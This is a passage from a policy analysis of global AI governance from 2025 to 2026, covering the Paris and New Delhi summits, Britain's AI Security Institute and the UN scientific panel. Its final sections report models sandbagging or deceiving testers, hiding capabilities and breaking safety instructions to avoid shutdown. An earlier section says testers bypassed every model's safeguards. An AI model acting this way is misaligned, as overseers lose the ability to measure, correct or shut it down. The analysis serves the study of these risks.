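| Subject | Chiefly frontier models | AI in general |
| Risks singled out | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | "information integrity" |
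| Main remedy | Shared science and national policies based on risk | A public-interest AI platform, and observatories for energy and jobs |

The most important change was in what governments considered urgent. Both texts start from the speed of AI development, which governments in Paris called "a major paradigm shift". At Bletchley they had concluded that they must quickly understand what could go wrong, whereas in Paris they concluded that they must quickly help poorer countries build their own AI capacity. The speed of AI can evidently support either conclusion, because people can't judge from speed alone whether to worry about a technology's dangers or about missing out on it.

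The word "frontier" does not appear in the Paris statement, and "risks" appears once, in the passage on information integrity. "Safe" is now one adjective in a list that includes "ethical", "secure" and "trustworthy". Governments commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety, but only "note" the voluntary commitments made there. Governments that signed both the Bletchley and Paris texts retracted nothing in Paris, but they did not repeat the claim that had made Bletchley notable.

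The case for international cooperation changed too. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and the summit's co-chair, told the leaders that AI was developing at "unprecedented scale and speed" and that countries depended deeply on one another, so governance needed a collective global effort, ThePrint reported. Governments had been making the same points about speed and borders since 2023. Modi also mentioned the need to address risks, but his argument did not depend on their being severe. The summit's statement relies on fairness, which would be a reason to include every country even if AI turned out to be relatively harmless.

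### Vance's speech and the American refusal

JD Vance, the American vice-president, rejected even this milder text. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," Vance (2025) said in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, adding that he was there to talk about opportunity. His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs instead of replacing workers. The Spectator introduced its transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, with his line that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

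Vance conceded that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", as Hodges (2025) quotes in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. He objected to basing law on precaution. He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly help the leading companies, which can afford to comply with rules that would put a start-up out of business. Campaigners at Bletchley had also accused the big companies of shaping the rules, but they responded by calling for stronger rules, while Vance wanted fewer.

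That argument has some force, but Tasioulas, Cofone and Green point out in *The Paris AI Summit* that someone who takes fair competition seriously should also ask whether a few companies ought to dominate the market. The Paris statement, which Vance's government would not sign, listed avoiding market concentration among its priorities.

Vance also applied the usual argument about cross-border harm to regulation instead of AI. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies police "so-called misinformation" and that its data-protection law burdened small firms with endless compliance costs. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted a country's rules to cover any model available there, but Vance objected to rules with that kind of reach. He still wanted "international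 regulatory regimes", provided they helped developers rather than stifling them.

The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style, risk-averse regulation. The US government gave no official reasons for not signing, as the Law Gazette noted, so the speech is the best public guide to its decision. CSIS reports that Washington disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. An official from a signatory country who attended the talks also blamed the multilateral language, according to a Financial Times article that circulates as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*.

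A negotiation over the final statement may have failed. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, cites a Times report that the Americans had insisted the statement omit existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. If the report is right, they got only the first. The statement does not mention existential risk, but it has sustainability in its title and cites UN General Assembly resolutions. The hosts were probably happy to leave existential risk out anyway. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the opening address dismissed it as science fiction, and that a leaked draft barely touched on Bletchley's aims.

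The organisers had little room to rewrite the text at the last minute. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that EU governments had voted to endorse it on 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

### Britain's different objection

Britain also refused to sign, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In July, a member of the House of Lords asked about the decision, and the minister who replied, Twycross (2025), gave the same explanation almost word for word. She added that Britain still intended to legislate on AI and that any law had to fit a broader global approach to AI security.

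The complaint about security is correct, since the statement contains nothing about biological weapons, cyberattacks or national security. The complaint about governance is weaker. The Paris text is vague, calling for "a global reflection" on a long list of questions, but the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain wrote, had no mechanism for global governance either.

Other explanations for Britain's refusal have circulated. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Tasioulas and colleagues thought Britain was aligning itself with Washington and already preferred less cautious regulation than the EU's. The trade body UKAI was pleased because it hoped the refusal would preserve opportunities to work with American partners. Downing Street denied following anyone: "This isn't about the US, this is about our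 own national interest." A person close to the British government, quoted in the Financial Times, called the wording "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the official complaint that it was too thin.

Britain's official reason for not signing was probably sincere, though perhaps incomplete. Britain had made the same security risks the centre of the Bletchley summit, and it reorganised its own institute around them three days after the Paris summit. It also signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it had no general objection to signing agreements. But it may also have wanted to stay close to Donald Trump's administration, since it could have signed the non-binding text and asked for more if its only objection was that the text was too weak.

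Whatever the motive, the two refusals came at the same time and people linked them. Britain, which said it wanted more attention to danger, was grouped with a government that wanted less. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact said Britain risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe AI. Saudi Arabia, which had endorsed Bletchley, is also absent from the Canadian list, and Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several other countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign.

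### Who missed which opportunity

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In its statement, the company predicted that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. It wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, security risks including loss of control, and disruption to jobs. It also wanted governments to enforce openness about the safety plans that companies had published voluntarily.

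Anthropic obviously benefits if people believe it is building something that powerful, but the enforcement it requested would have bound Anthropic too. Many people could dismiss the forecast as salesmanship in February 2025, but it looks much less extravagant in December 2026. The part about democracies staying ahead is more awkward, because a summit that took it up would have been a strange place to seek cooperation with China.

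The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, went further and urged countries not to sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh gives the most detailed account of what these critics thought had been lost. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific assessment commissioned after Bletchley, had come out days earlier. It was discussed in a back room, while participants hurriedly arranged sessions on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city.

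Tasioulas and colleagues also called the summit a missed opportunity in the title of their commentary, but they welcomed the move away from existential threats and towards human rights, work and sustainability. They regretted instead that the leading democracies could not agree on a common approach. A contributor to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* thought the summit had failed to deal with the global inequalities that AI was making worse.

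France and India defended a broad agenda against critics who wanted to return to Bletchley's. In the press kit, the French government argued that all leaders should be able to discuss "all the concerns raised by AI", including disinformation, intellectual property, market concentration and access to data as well as ethics and security. Bouverot wrote there that people consulted around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the Indian official Singh and the French official Verdier, took a similarly broad view. The two had co-chaired a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society groups, which looked for common ground on subjects ranging from technical standards to safety frameworks.

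The strongest defence of the summit's broad agenda is that most countries build no frontier models, so they would have little part in a discussion confined to those models. This is right about participation, but it is a less convincing reason to say so little about severe risks. A country with no AI industry would still suffer from an engineered pandemic, and might cope with it worse than a rich country would. Such countries have good reason to want a say in frontier safety, and the Paris summit could have given them one.

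The wide agenda did little to address present harms either, which the campaigners shut out of Bletchley had cared about. Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of these harms "notably muted". Still, he did not want a future summit to cover everything at once, because he expected that to produce confusion and watered-down texts. He proposed a separate, narrower process for security risks, which he thought the United States would find easier to accept because it would not require regulation across the whole of society. That process would include fewer countries, which would renew the complaint about who was excluded.

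### Britain's institute changes its name

On 14 February, three days after the summit closed, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he presented AI as a danger to the British people, to their way of life, and to the "sovereignty and stability" that way of life depends on.

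It is debatable how much changed besides the name. In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess what frontier models could contribute to research with both civilian and military uses. Kyle also told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

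The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programmes in his department were handling those matters. The government seems to have chosen these exclusions with an American audience in mind, since senior figures around Trump had attacked "woke" AI safety for its concern with bias and misinformation. There may also have been a practical reason, since scientists who test whether models can help with nerve agents may not be the right people to settle arguments about discrimination.

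Loss of control stayed in the remit, which is surprising given the new name. "Security" usually suggests an enemy, but a system can escape its operators without one. Kyle told the conference that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". This was stronger than anything in the Paris statement, and stronger than Sunak's description of the risk in 2023 as an unlikely, extreme case.

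Kyle also had more evidence than Sunak, at least about misuse. The institute's research showed that models first reached PhD-level performance on sets of chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and testers had got past the safeguards of every model they tried. These results showed that capability was rising while the protections stayed weak, although answering exam questions is not the same as making a weapon. Kyle had less evidence about loss of control, and said that "we don't yet know the full extent of these risks".

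Kyle's speech seems to fit only part of what Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde meant by securitisation. It comes close to claiming a threat to the nation's existence, and "at all costs" sounds like a case for breaking normal rules. But he asked for no exceptional powers, and promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access" and "not a blocker to innovation". The closest he came to an exceptional measure was secrecy, since Britain would share its test results with allies but not discuss them publicly. The government also did not act as governments usually do when they face a mortal threat. On the same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute evaluates, to explore using the company's assistant Claude in public services.

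Britain had therefore adopted the language of security while keeping its ordinary, voluntary measures. The security services took up this language too. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, included AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control" among potential future risks in his annual threat update, according to the House of Lords Library. He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

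### Europe's concern with competitiveness

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke right after Vance, who did not stay for her speech. According to CSIS, she said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced InvestAI, a plan to add €50 billion to the €150 billion that companies and investors had already pledged. She also promoted "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI.

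European leaders still supported regulation. The first provisions of the AI Act had come into force on 2 February, and Macron told the summit that "we need these rules for AI to move forward". He was defending rules mainly as a means to growth, on the reasoning that people will buy a technology they trust. Kyle made the same argument in Munich. The argument is sensible for some rules, but it gives a government little reason to keep one that businesses find expensive. That same week, Tasioulas and colleagues noted that the EU had abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. They suspected that American pressure, including the threat of tariffs, was nudging Europe towards deregulation.

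France kept to the Paris approach when it hosted the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026. According to Brookings, France invited the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, to a working lunch with the G7 leaders about regulation and computing infrastructure. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's scheme under which developers report how they manage risks.

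According to the Financial Times article, Europe also hoped that the spending announced in Paris would give it a place in the AI industry and make it less reliant on the United States and China. Macron had written in the French government's press kit that the future of AI was a matter of "sovereignty and strategic independence".

Europe has reason to fear dependence, because a continent that rents its models and chips from abroad can lose access to them. Vance had also just shown how an American government might respond to European rules it disliked. With its own computing power, Europe could regulate with less fear of retaliation and would have more to offer in negotiations over international limits. But the returns on some €200 billion of investment would then depend on rapid progress, which would make those limits harder to accept.

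## The New Delhi summit, 2026

The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the first of the series in the global South. At the previous summit in Paris, European leaders had worried about having to rent their AI from abroad, and they had about €200 billion to address this. Most countries share that worry but have far less money. India built its summit around these countries and presented unequal access to AI as the main problem.

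The organisers opened the summit to the public. About 300,000 people came, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). S. Krishnan, a senior official in India's IT ministry, said this was a deliberate effort to democratise the summit. The Brookings paper, whose contributors attended, describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

### Access as the problem

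Narendra Modi told the opening session that "AI must be democratized", according to the text on the prime minister's website (PMINDIA, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He wanted AI to become a means of "inclusion and empowerment, especially across the Global South". At the leaders' session he asked for the Global South's priorities to be at the centre of AI governance.

There is good evidence that access is unequal. Bengio and colleagues reported that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably still below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Britain had weaker evidence for loss of control in 2023. But low use is only a problem if people would benefit from using AI more, and the figures don't show how much they would.

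Discussion of risk at the summit focused mostly on harms that were already happening to people. In posts collected in PMINDIA's *PM shares the glimpses of inauguration of AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Modi warned that deepfakes were "destabilizing open societies" and called for watermarks, clear labelling of sources and more care over children's safety. PMINDIA's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) adds a proposal for transparent, or "glass box", safety rules.

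Modi came closest to addressing loss of control when he compared AI to satellite navigation. He said people should give AI "the open sky" but keep command in their own hands, just as a driver decides whether to take the route GPS suggests. This reassuring comparison assumes that people can keep command of AI, which is the point in dispute. People don't worry that a navigation system will deceive the driver or resist being switched off, but ministers in Seoul had wanted laboratories to test AI for those behaviours.

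India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had taken both subjects seriously in his foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, published shortly before the summit. He called safety and security "critical priorities" and highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises a particular safeguard if its model proves to have a particular ability. He also wrote that for India and the global South, safety was closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions were ready, and that fair access to data and computing power was essential. This makes sense, because a country without computers or trained people can't test a model for itself. The summit's declaration included very little of what he wrote.

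### What governments agreed to

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi declaration with a list of its endorsers. The declaration does not contain the words "frontier", "safety", "risk" or "harm". The passage closest to the subject of Bletchley is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, governments recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They add that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important".

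That last phrase is all that remained of the concern about the understanding gap. At Bletchley, governments had wanted better understanding because AI might cause catastrophic harm. In New Delhi, they valued security because it builds trust, which in turn helps people benefit from AI. Nothing in the text indicates that any government thought AI might be dangerous.

The declaration is hardly stronger on access, although access was meant to be the focus. Governments recognise the importance of making "AI resources" affordable and available to all countries. They don't name chips or computing power, and no government promises another any money, equipment or computing time. They "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a "voluntary and non-binding framework" for promoting access.

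The declaration treats most of the other initiatives similarly, and the word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. Governments take note of a collection of successful AI uses for other countries to copy, a network of scientific institutions, and a playbook on training workers. They "recognize" the Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, benchmarks and good practice that could become useful to small regulators that cannot afford to build their own tests.

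### Who endorsed it, and why they could

The ministry lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Earlier reports give lower figures because governments kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined.

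The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the text. So did adversaries such as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, which suggests that it asks little of its endorsers. Despite China's endorsement, Chinese participation in the summit was "almost nonexistent", according to a participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, because the event overlapped with Chinese New Year.

The American endorsement is more surprising, since the United States had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. Much of the explanation is that the drafters left out all the terms the Americans reportedly disliked in Paris, such as "diversity" and "United Nations", as well as the word "governance". The New Delhi text treats AI's energy use as a matter of efficiency, and governments agree in it to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty".

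Negotiators had settled all this before the summit opened. A revised draft dated 10 February, circulated among EU governments as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version. The draft doesn't show who asked for which words.

Brookings suggests that the endorsement might show some American openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration rejects binding rules and new international bodies. That may be right, but the endorsement is weak evidence of what else the administration would accept, because a government gives up nothing by endorsing a text like this one.

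Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its record. In Paris it had asked for more on global governance and national security, and the New Delhi declaration mentions neither. If those were its real reasons for refusing in Paris, it should have refused again. The simplest explanation is that the Americans were signing this time, though British ministers may also have decided that not signing the Paris statement had gained them nothing.

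The declaration is about sharing AI with the global South, but it has surprisingly little African support. The list of endorsers includes only 12 African countries, fewer than a quarter of the continent's states. Nigeria, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, is not on it. Neither are South Africa and the African Union, whose Commission had joined the Paris statement. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so more than two dozen participants did not endorse the declaration, though they did not necessarily object to it.

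### "We totally reject global governance of AI"

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he told the summit on Friday 20 February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He described this as something the Trump administration had "now said many times". The full text of his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), shows that he accepted some rules. He called frameworks that safeguard the public interest "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI", but thought that governance "must be local".

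Vance had argued in Paris that regulation would hurt start-ups. Kratsios repeated that argument and added one based on the host's theme of access. Focusing on safety and "speculative risks", he said, "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy".

Kratsios named two barriers that developing countries face and rich countries don't: the cost of the technology and a shortage of people with the skills to deploy it. He did not list safety rules, although a developer may not bother with a small, poor market if a rule makes every new model expensive to approve. He also mentioned a third obstacle, which the declaration leaves out. He said a framework of the previous American administration, which Trump had repealed, prevented AI exports and put partners such as India in "a supposed second tier".

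His remedy was for countries to buy American AI. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American firms. Several US agencies would help developing countries pay for American chips, data centres and models, and a new branch of the Peace Corps, the US volunteer programme, would send technical staff to help run them. Another initiative would include partner countries' own AI companies in the package.

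Kratsios called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies took much the same view of most countries in a report released alongside the summit, but they advised governments to identify where they depend on others and spread that dependence across several suppliers. A country that accepted the whole American offer, by contrast, would own its data centre but rely on one foreign power for what goes inside it.

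### What African governments say about AI

Modi and Kratsios both claimed to know what developing countries need. For Africa, there is some evidence of what governments themselves have emphasised. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. It also covers national AI strategies and policy frameworks, including the African Union's. The introduction puts the number of countries with strategies at twelve, but the method section and results list thirteen.

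The researchers read each text in full and graded it by hand, after deciding that they had too few documents, of too many kinds, for software to sort by topic. For strategies, they recorded the tone (enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious), the emphasis on development, the attention to safety, and how specific the document was about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. They sorted each government's speeches and statements into one of three postures. "Development Champions" talk mainly about growth. "Governance Advocates" stress ethics, regulation and responsible use, and "Strategic Balancers" combine big ambitions with some substance on governance.

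The grades for safety vary a great deal:

| Government | Safety in its strategy | Safety in its statements | Posture in its statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
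| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development Champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Uganda | Not graded | Low | Development Champion |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not graded | Not graded |

The grades for development hardly vary. Every strategy gets "high", and so do every government's statements except Morocco's, which get "medium". Nigeria ties AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub, and poorer countries with little digital capacity, such as Benin and Mauritania, use much the same language. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that development framing is universal.

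The paper's second finding is that when African governments discuss safety, they overwhelmingly mean "proximate" risks, which come from systems already in use. These include disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. "Structural" risks include the concentration of AI power in a few states or companies, the erosion of democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risks, but the documents largely lack sustained attention to structural risks.

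Several governments are more careful in their strategies than in their speeches. Ethiopia is the clearest case, with a medium-high grade for its strategy and a low one for its statements. Iluobe and Selvan open with a line from its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Officials drafting a strategy have room for caveats, whereas a leader giving a speech is usually trying to attract investors.

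Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge most of the study's limits. The sample is small, with thirty-five documents from eleven bodies, or about three each. They had to leave out some material because of language, and they included only occasions where AI was the main subject. Strategies tend to promise more than a government can carry out, so the grades measure what governments present in public, not what they do. These are also the continent's most engaged governments, since most African states have no AI strategy.

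The paper reports no check of whether a second reader would give the same grades. Its conclusion also goes too far in describing structural risks as getting seemingly "no attention at all" in the strategies. Kenya's strategy lists "data colonialism" and the power of platforms among its concerns, which sound a lot like concentrated power and dependence on foreign technology. The governments seem to neglect a narrower set of dangers, those that come from the models themselves.

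The study also does not show that African governments are unusual in putting adoption first. Iluobe and Selvan grade no other continent, and they state that Africa is not alone in this. In New Delhi, all the G7 countries endorsed a declaration that contains less about risk than Nigeria's strategy does.

### Is frontier risk a rich-country concern?

One explanation for the pattern is that AI safety is something of a luxury good, which governments fund once they have met more basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan cite the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said that Africa should not even be discussing AI while it lacks electricity. A minister who must choose between a clinic and a team to study loss of control over AI will choose the clinic, and that choice is hard to fault. The argument is stronger because such a team could do little in a city like Lusaka, which has no frontier developer to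 inspect.

Iluobe and Selvan think the explanation has some merit but is incomplete. They argue that the most important AI risks for Africa are not distant. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions, and OpenAI has documented attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. They also argue that outsiders partly create the supposed trade-off between safety and opportunity, because large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize.

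The first reply is true but doesn't fully answer the objection. Doctored audio is not a frontier risk, and a government could take it very seriously while leaving catastrophic risk to the US and UK. The second reply is plausible, but the study's evidence consists of what governments said, which can't show who persuaded them.

Iluobe and Selvan's better argument is about who writes the rules. Africa produces less than 0.5 percent of the world's machine-learning and large language models, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Yet people there will use the same models, and they cite research showing that safety evaluations designed elsewhere don't carry over reliably to African conditions, partly because Africa has so many languages. Iluobe and Selvan fear "governance dependency", in which countries import their rules along with their technology.

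This avoids the argument that frontier safety is a luxury. Scarcity is a good reason for a poor country to spend little on frontier safety, but not to give up a say in the rules. Even without a laboratory, a government can ask developers to test their models in its languages, or demand a warning when a test goes badly. A country that can't reduce a danger at home also depends more than others on what foreign governments and companies do about it. So if the danger is real, the poorest countries have the strongest interest in international rules. The access frame, however, gives them little help in judging whether it is real.

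AI companies brought the two subjects a little closer in New Delhi by making the New Delhi Frontier Model Voluntary Commitments. According to *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026), these include a clear though non-binding requirement to evaluate models in multiple languages, the first of its kind. Such tests could show where a model that works well in English fails in Amharic, and perhaps where its safeguards fail too. But the commitments are much milder than those companies made in Seoul about severe risks.

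### What passes to Geneva

In New Delhi, the companies also promised to study how people use AI and to publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. This deadline should be easier to meet than the Seoul one, because the companies can also use the findings to advertise their products.

Switzerland will host that summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the plan in New Delhi and seemed to want something firmer than India had produced. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that the meeting would focus on international law and building commonly accepted global rules. Parmelin urged smaller nations to "organise" so that the future of technology would not lie "in just a few hands of big powers". The Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian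 Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026) also stressed international law, along with fundamental rights. Kratsios rejected global governance the next day.

Plans for the Geneva summit have since become softer. In August, the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gave the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with two priorities: AI as "a driver of prosperity and progress for all", and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The first priority resembles the language of the New Delhi summit. The second brings back the word "safe", but the announcement mentions neither global rules nor international law. The Federal Council, Switzerland's executive, put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of preparations. She ran CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, from 2016 to 2025, and may be better placed than most diplomats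 to bring together scientists from rival countries.

Access to AI remains on the agenda. In July the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said that Switzerland wanted to emphasise everyone's participation in AI, including developing countries', according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Speaking for about 40 countries, he listed the threats as arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions.

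Neither Swiss announcement mentions frontier models or loss of control, but the hosts have left room to add them. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the programme as open enough to accommodate "developments in a rapidly evolving field", and invites governments, companies, researchers and civil society to a series of preparatory events. If the Geneva summit also omits frontier risk, the next opportunity in this series will be the 2028 summit, which Swissinfo reports the United Arab Emirates will host.

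## The United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025–2026

The host of each AI summit chose its subject, which partly explains why frontier risk dominated the agenda at Bletchley but was absent from the New Delhi declaration. The United Nations has meanwhile built a forum that no single host controls. It consists of a panel of scientists who assess the evidence on AI and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss what to do about it.

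### One resolution, two bodies

The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue both come from General Assembly resolution 79/325, which governments adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Consensus means that no government called for a vote, so it doesn't show that every government was enthusiastic. The resolution carried out a promise governments had made a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

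Neither the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) nor the Global Dialogue can make rules. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside other UN conferences in Geneva or New York. Its subjects range from trustworthy AI and human rights to open-source software, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The Panel publishes an annual report and shorter briefs, and must not prescribe policy.

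The resolution also excludes military AI from both bodies' work, which probably made consensus easier but is awkward. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the first Dialogue that AI "does not respect that line", because the same models and chips had already reached the battlefield. The quotation comes from the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first day.

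Guterres issued an open call for panel candidates, IISD reported, and Brookings writes that the selection ranged across 140 countries. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight members are from Africa. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. All members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries.

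The consensus ended when the General Assembly had to appoint the panel's members. In February 2026 it approved the list by 117 votes to 2, the Associated Press reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The United States had already spoken against the wider project at a Security Council debate in September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

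This objection is weak against the panel itself, because its 40 scientists are not allowed to prescribe policy, but it makes more sense as a worry about what comes next. A shared account of a danger is often the first step towards shared rules, and within five months Guterres was presenting the panel's findings and calling for "common baselines for frontier systems" in the same speech.

### Why testing cannot keep up

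The members had about six weeks to write their preliminary report, which came out on 1 July 2026. No government edited it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which people often suggest as the model for AI, spends years on each assessment, and governments approve its summaries line by line. Ressa described the AI report as the minimum on which all 40 members agreed, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The printed disclaimer is slightly weaker. Members affirm broad agreement, but none has to endorse every point.

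The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026, section 2.1) argues that AI capabilities "are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them". This claim combines the understanding gap with the pace argument, and the panel supports it mostly by citing problems with tests.

When a government wants to know whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, the developer has probably designed the test, and government experts mostly see the results that the developer decides to share. Medicines and aircraft have to pass rigorous independent assessment, but the panel writes that assurance of safety for frontier AI depends largely on "developer goodwill".

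The score may also overstate or understate the model's capability. If the questions are public, the model may have memorised the answers during training, which would inflate its score. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some can deceive the people testing them, so a model could lower its score by deliberately doing badly. A regulator who doesn't know which of these happened can't correct for it.

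Many tests have also become too easy to distinguish very capable models from even better ones. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36 percent in 2023 to about 95 percent. On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, the best score rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. Two months after the panel reported, an OpenAI model scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

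AI agents are harder to test. An agent plans and acts towards a goal by itself, using tools such as a web browser, so testers have to judge a long series of actions in a realistic setting instead of a single answer. When several agents interact, they may also fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude, which testing them one at a time will not reveal.

The panel suggests three kinds of response:

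- Testers can build live environments in which a model has to carry out a task. These cost much more than a quiz, and few organisations have paid for them.
- Researchers can look inside the model, for instance by training a second program to read its internal activity and predict whether it is being honest. For closed models, outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them deeper access than most evaluators have now.
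- Developers and regulators can keep watching after release, through incident reports and anonymised usage data. This works poorly for open models, which people can run where the developer sees nothing.

The panel concludes that the problem is "serious but not insurmountable". That seems fair, although each of the three needs either money that few have spent or access that companies have not yet given.

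### What the panel says about control

The panel found that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems "are lacking". Existing oversight works poorly on models that pretend to share their trainers' goals or hide what they can do. The panel also found "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they already don't. In laboratory settings, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

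The accumulating cases of failure are more informative than the lack of a guarantee, since companies also hire people whose conduct nobody can guarantee. The cases show that the failure happens, but not how often it would happen outside a laboratory or how much damage it would do. The panel gives no probability for a catastrophe and states only that the gap between capabilities and ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

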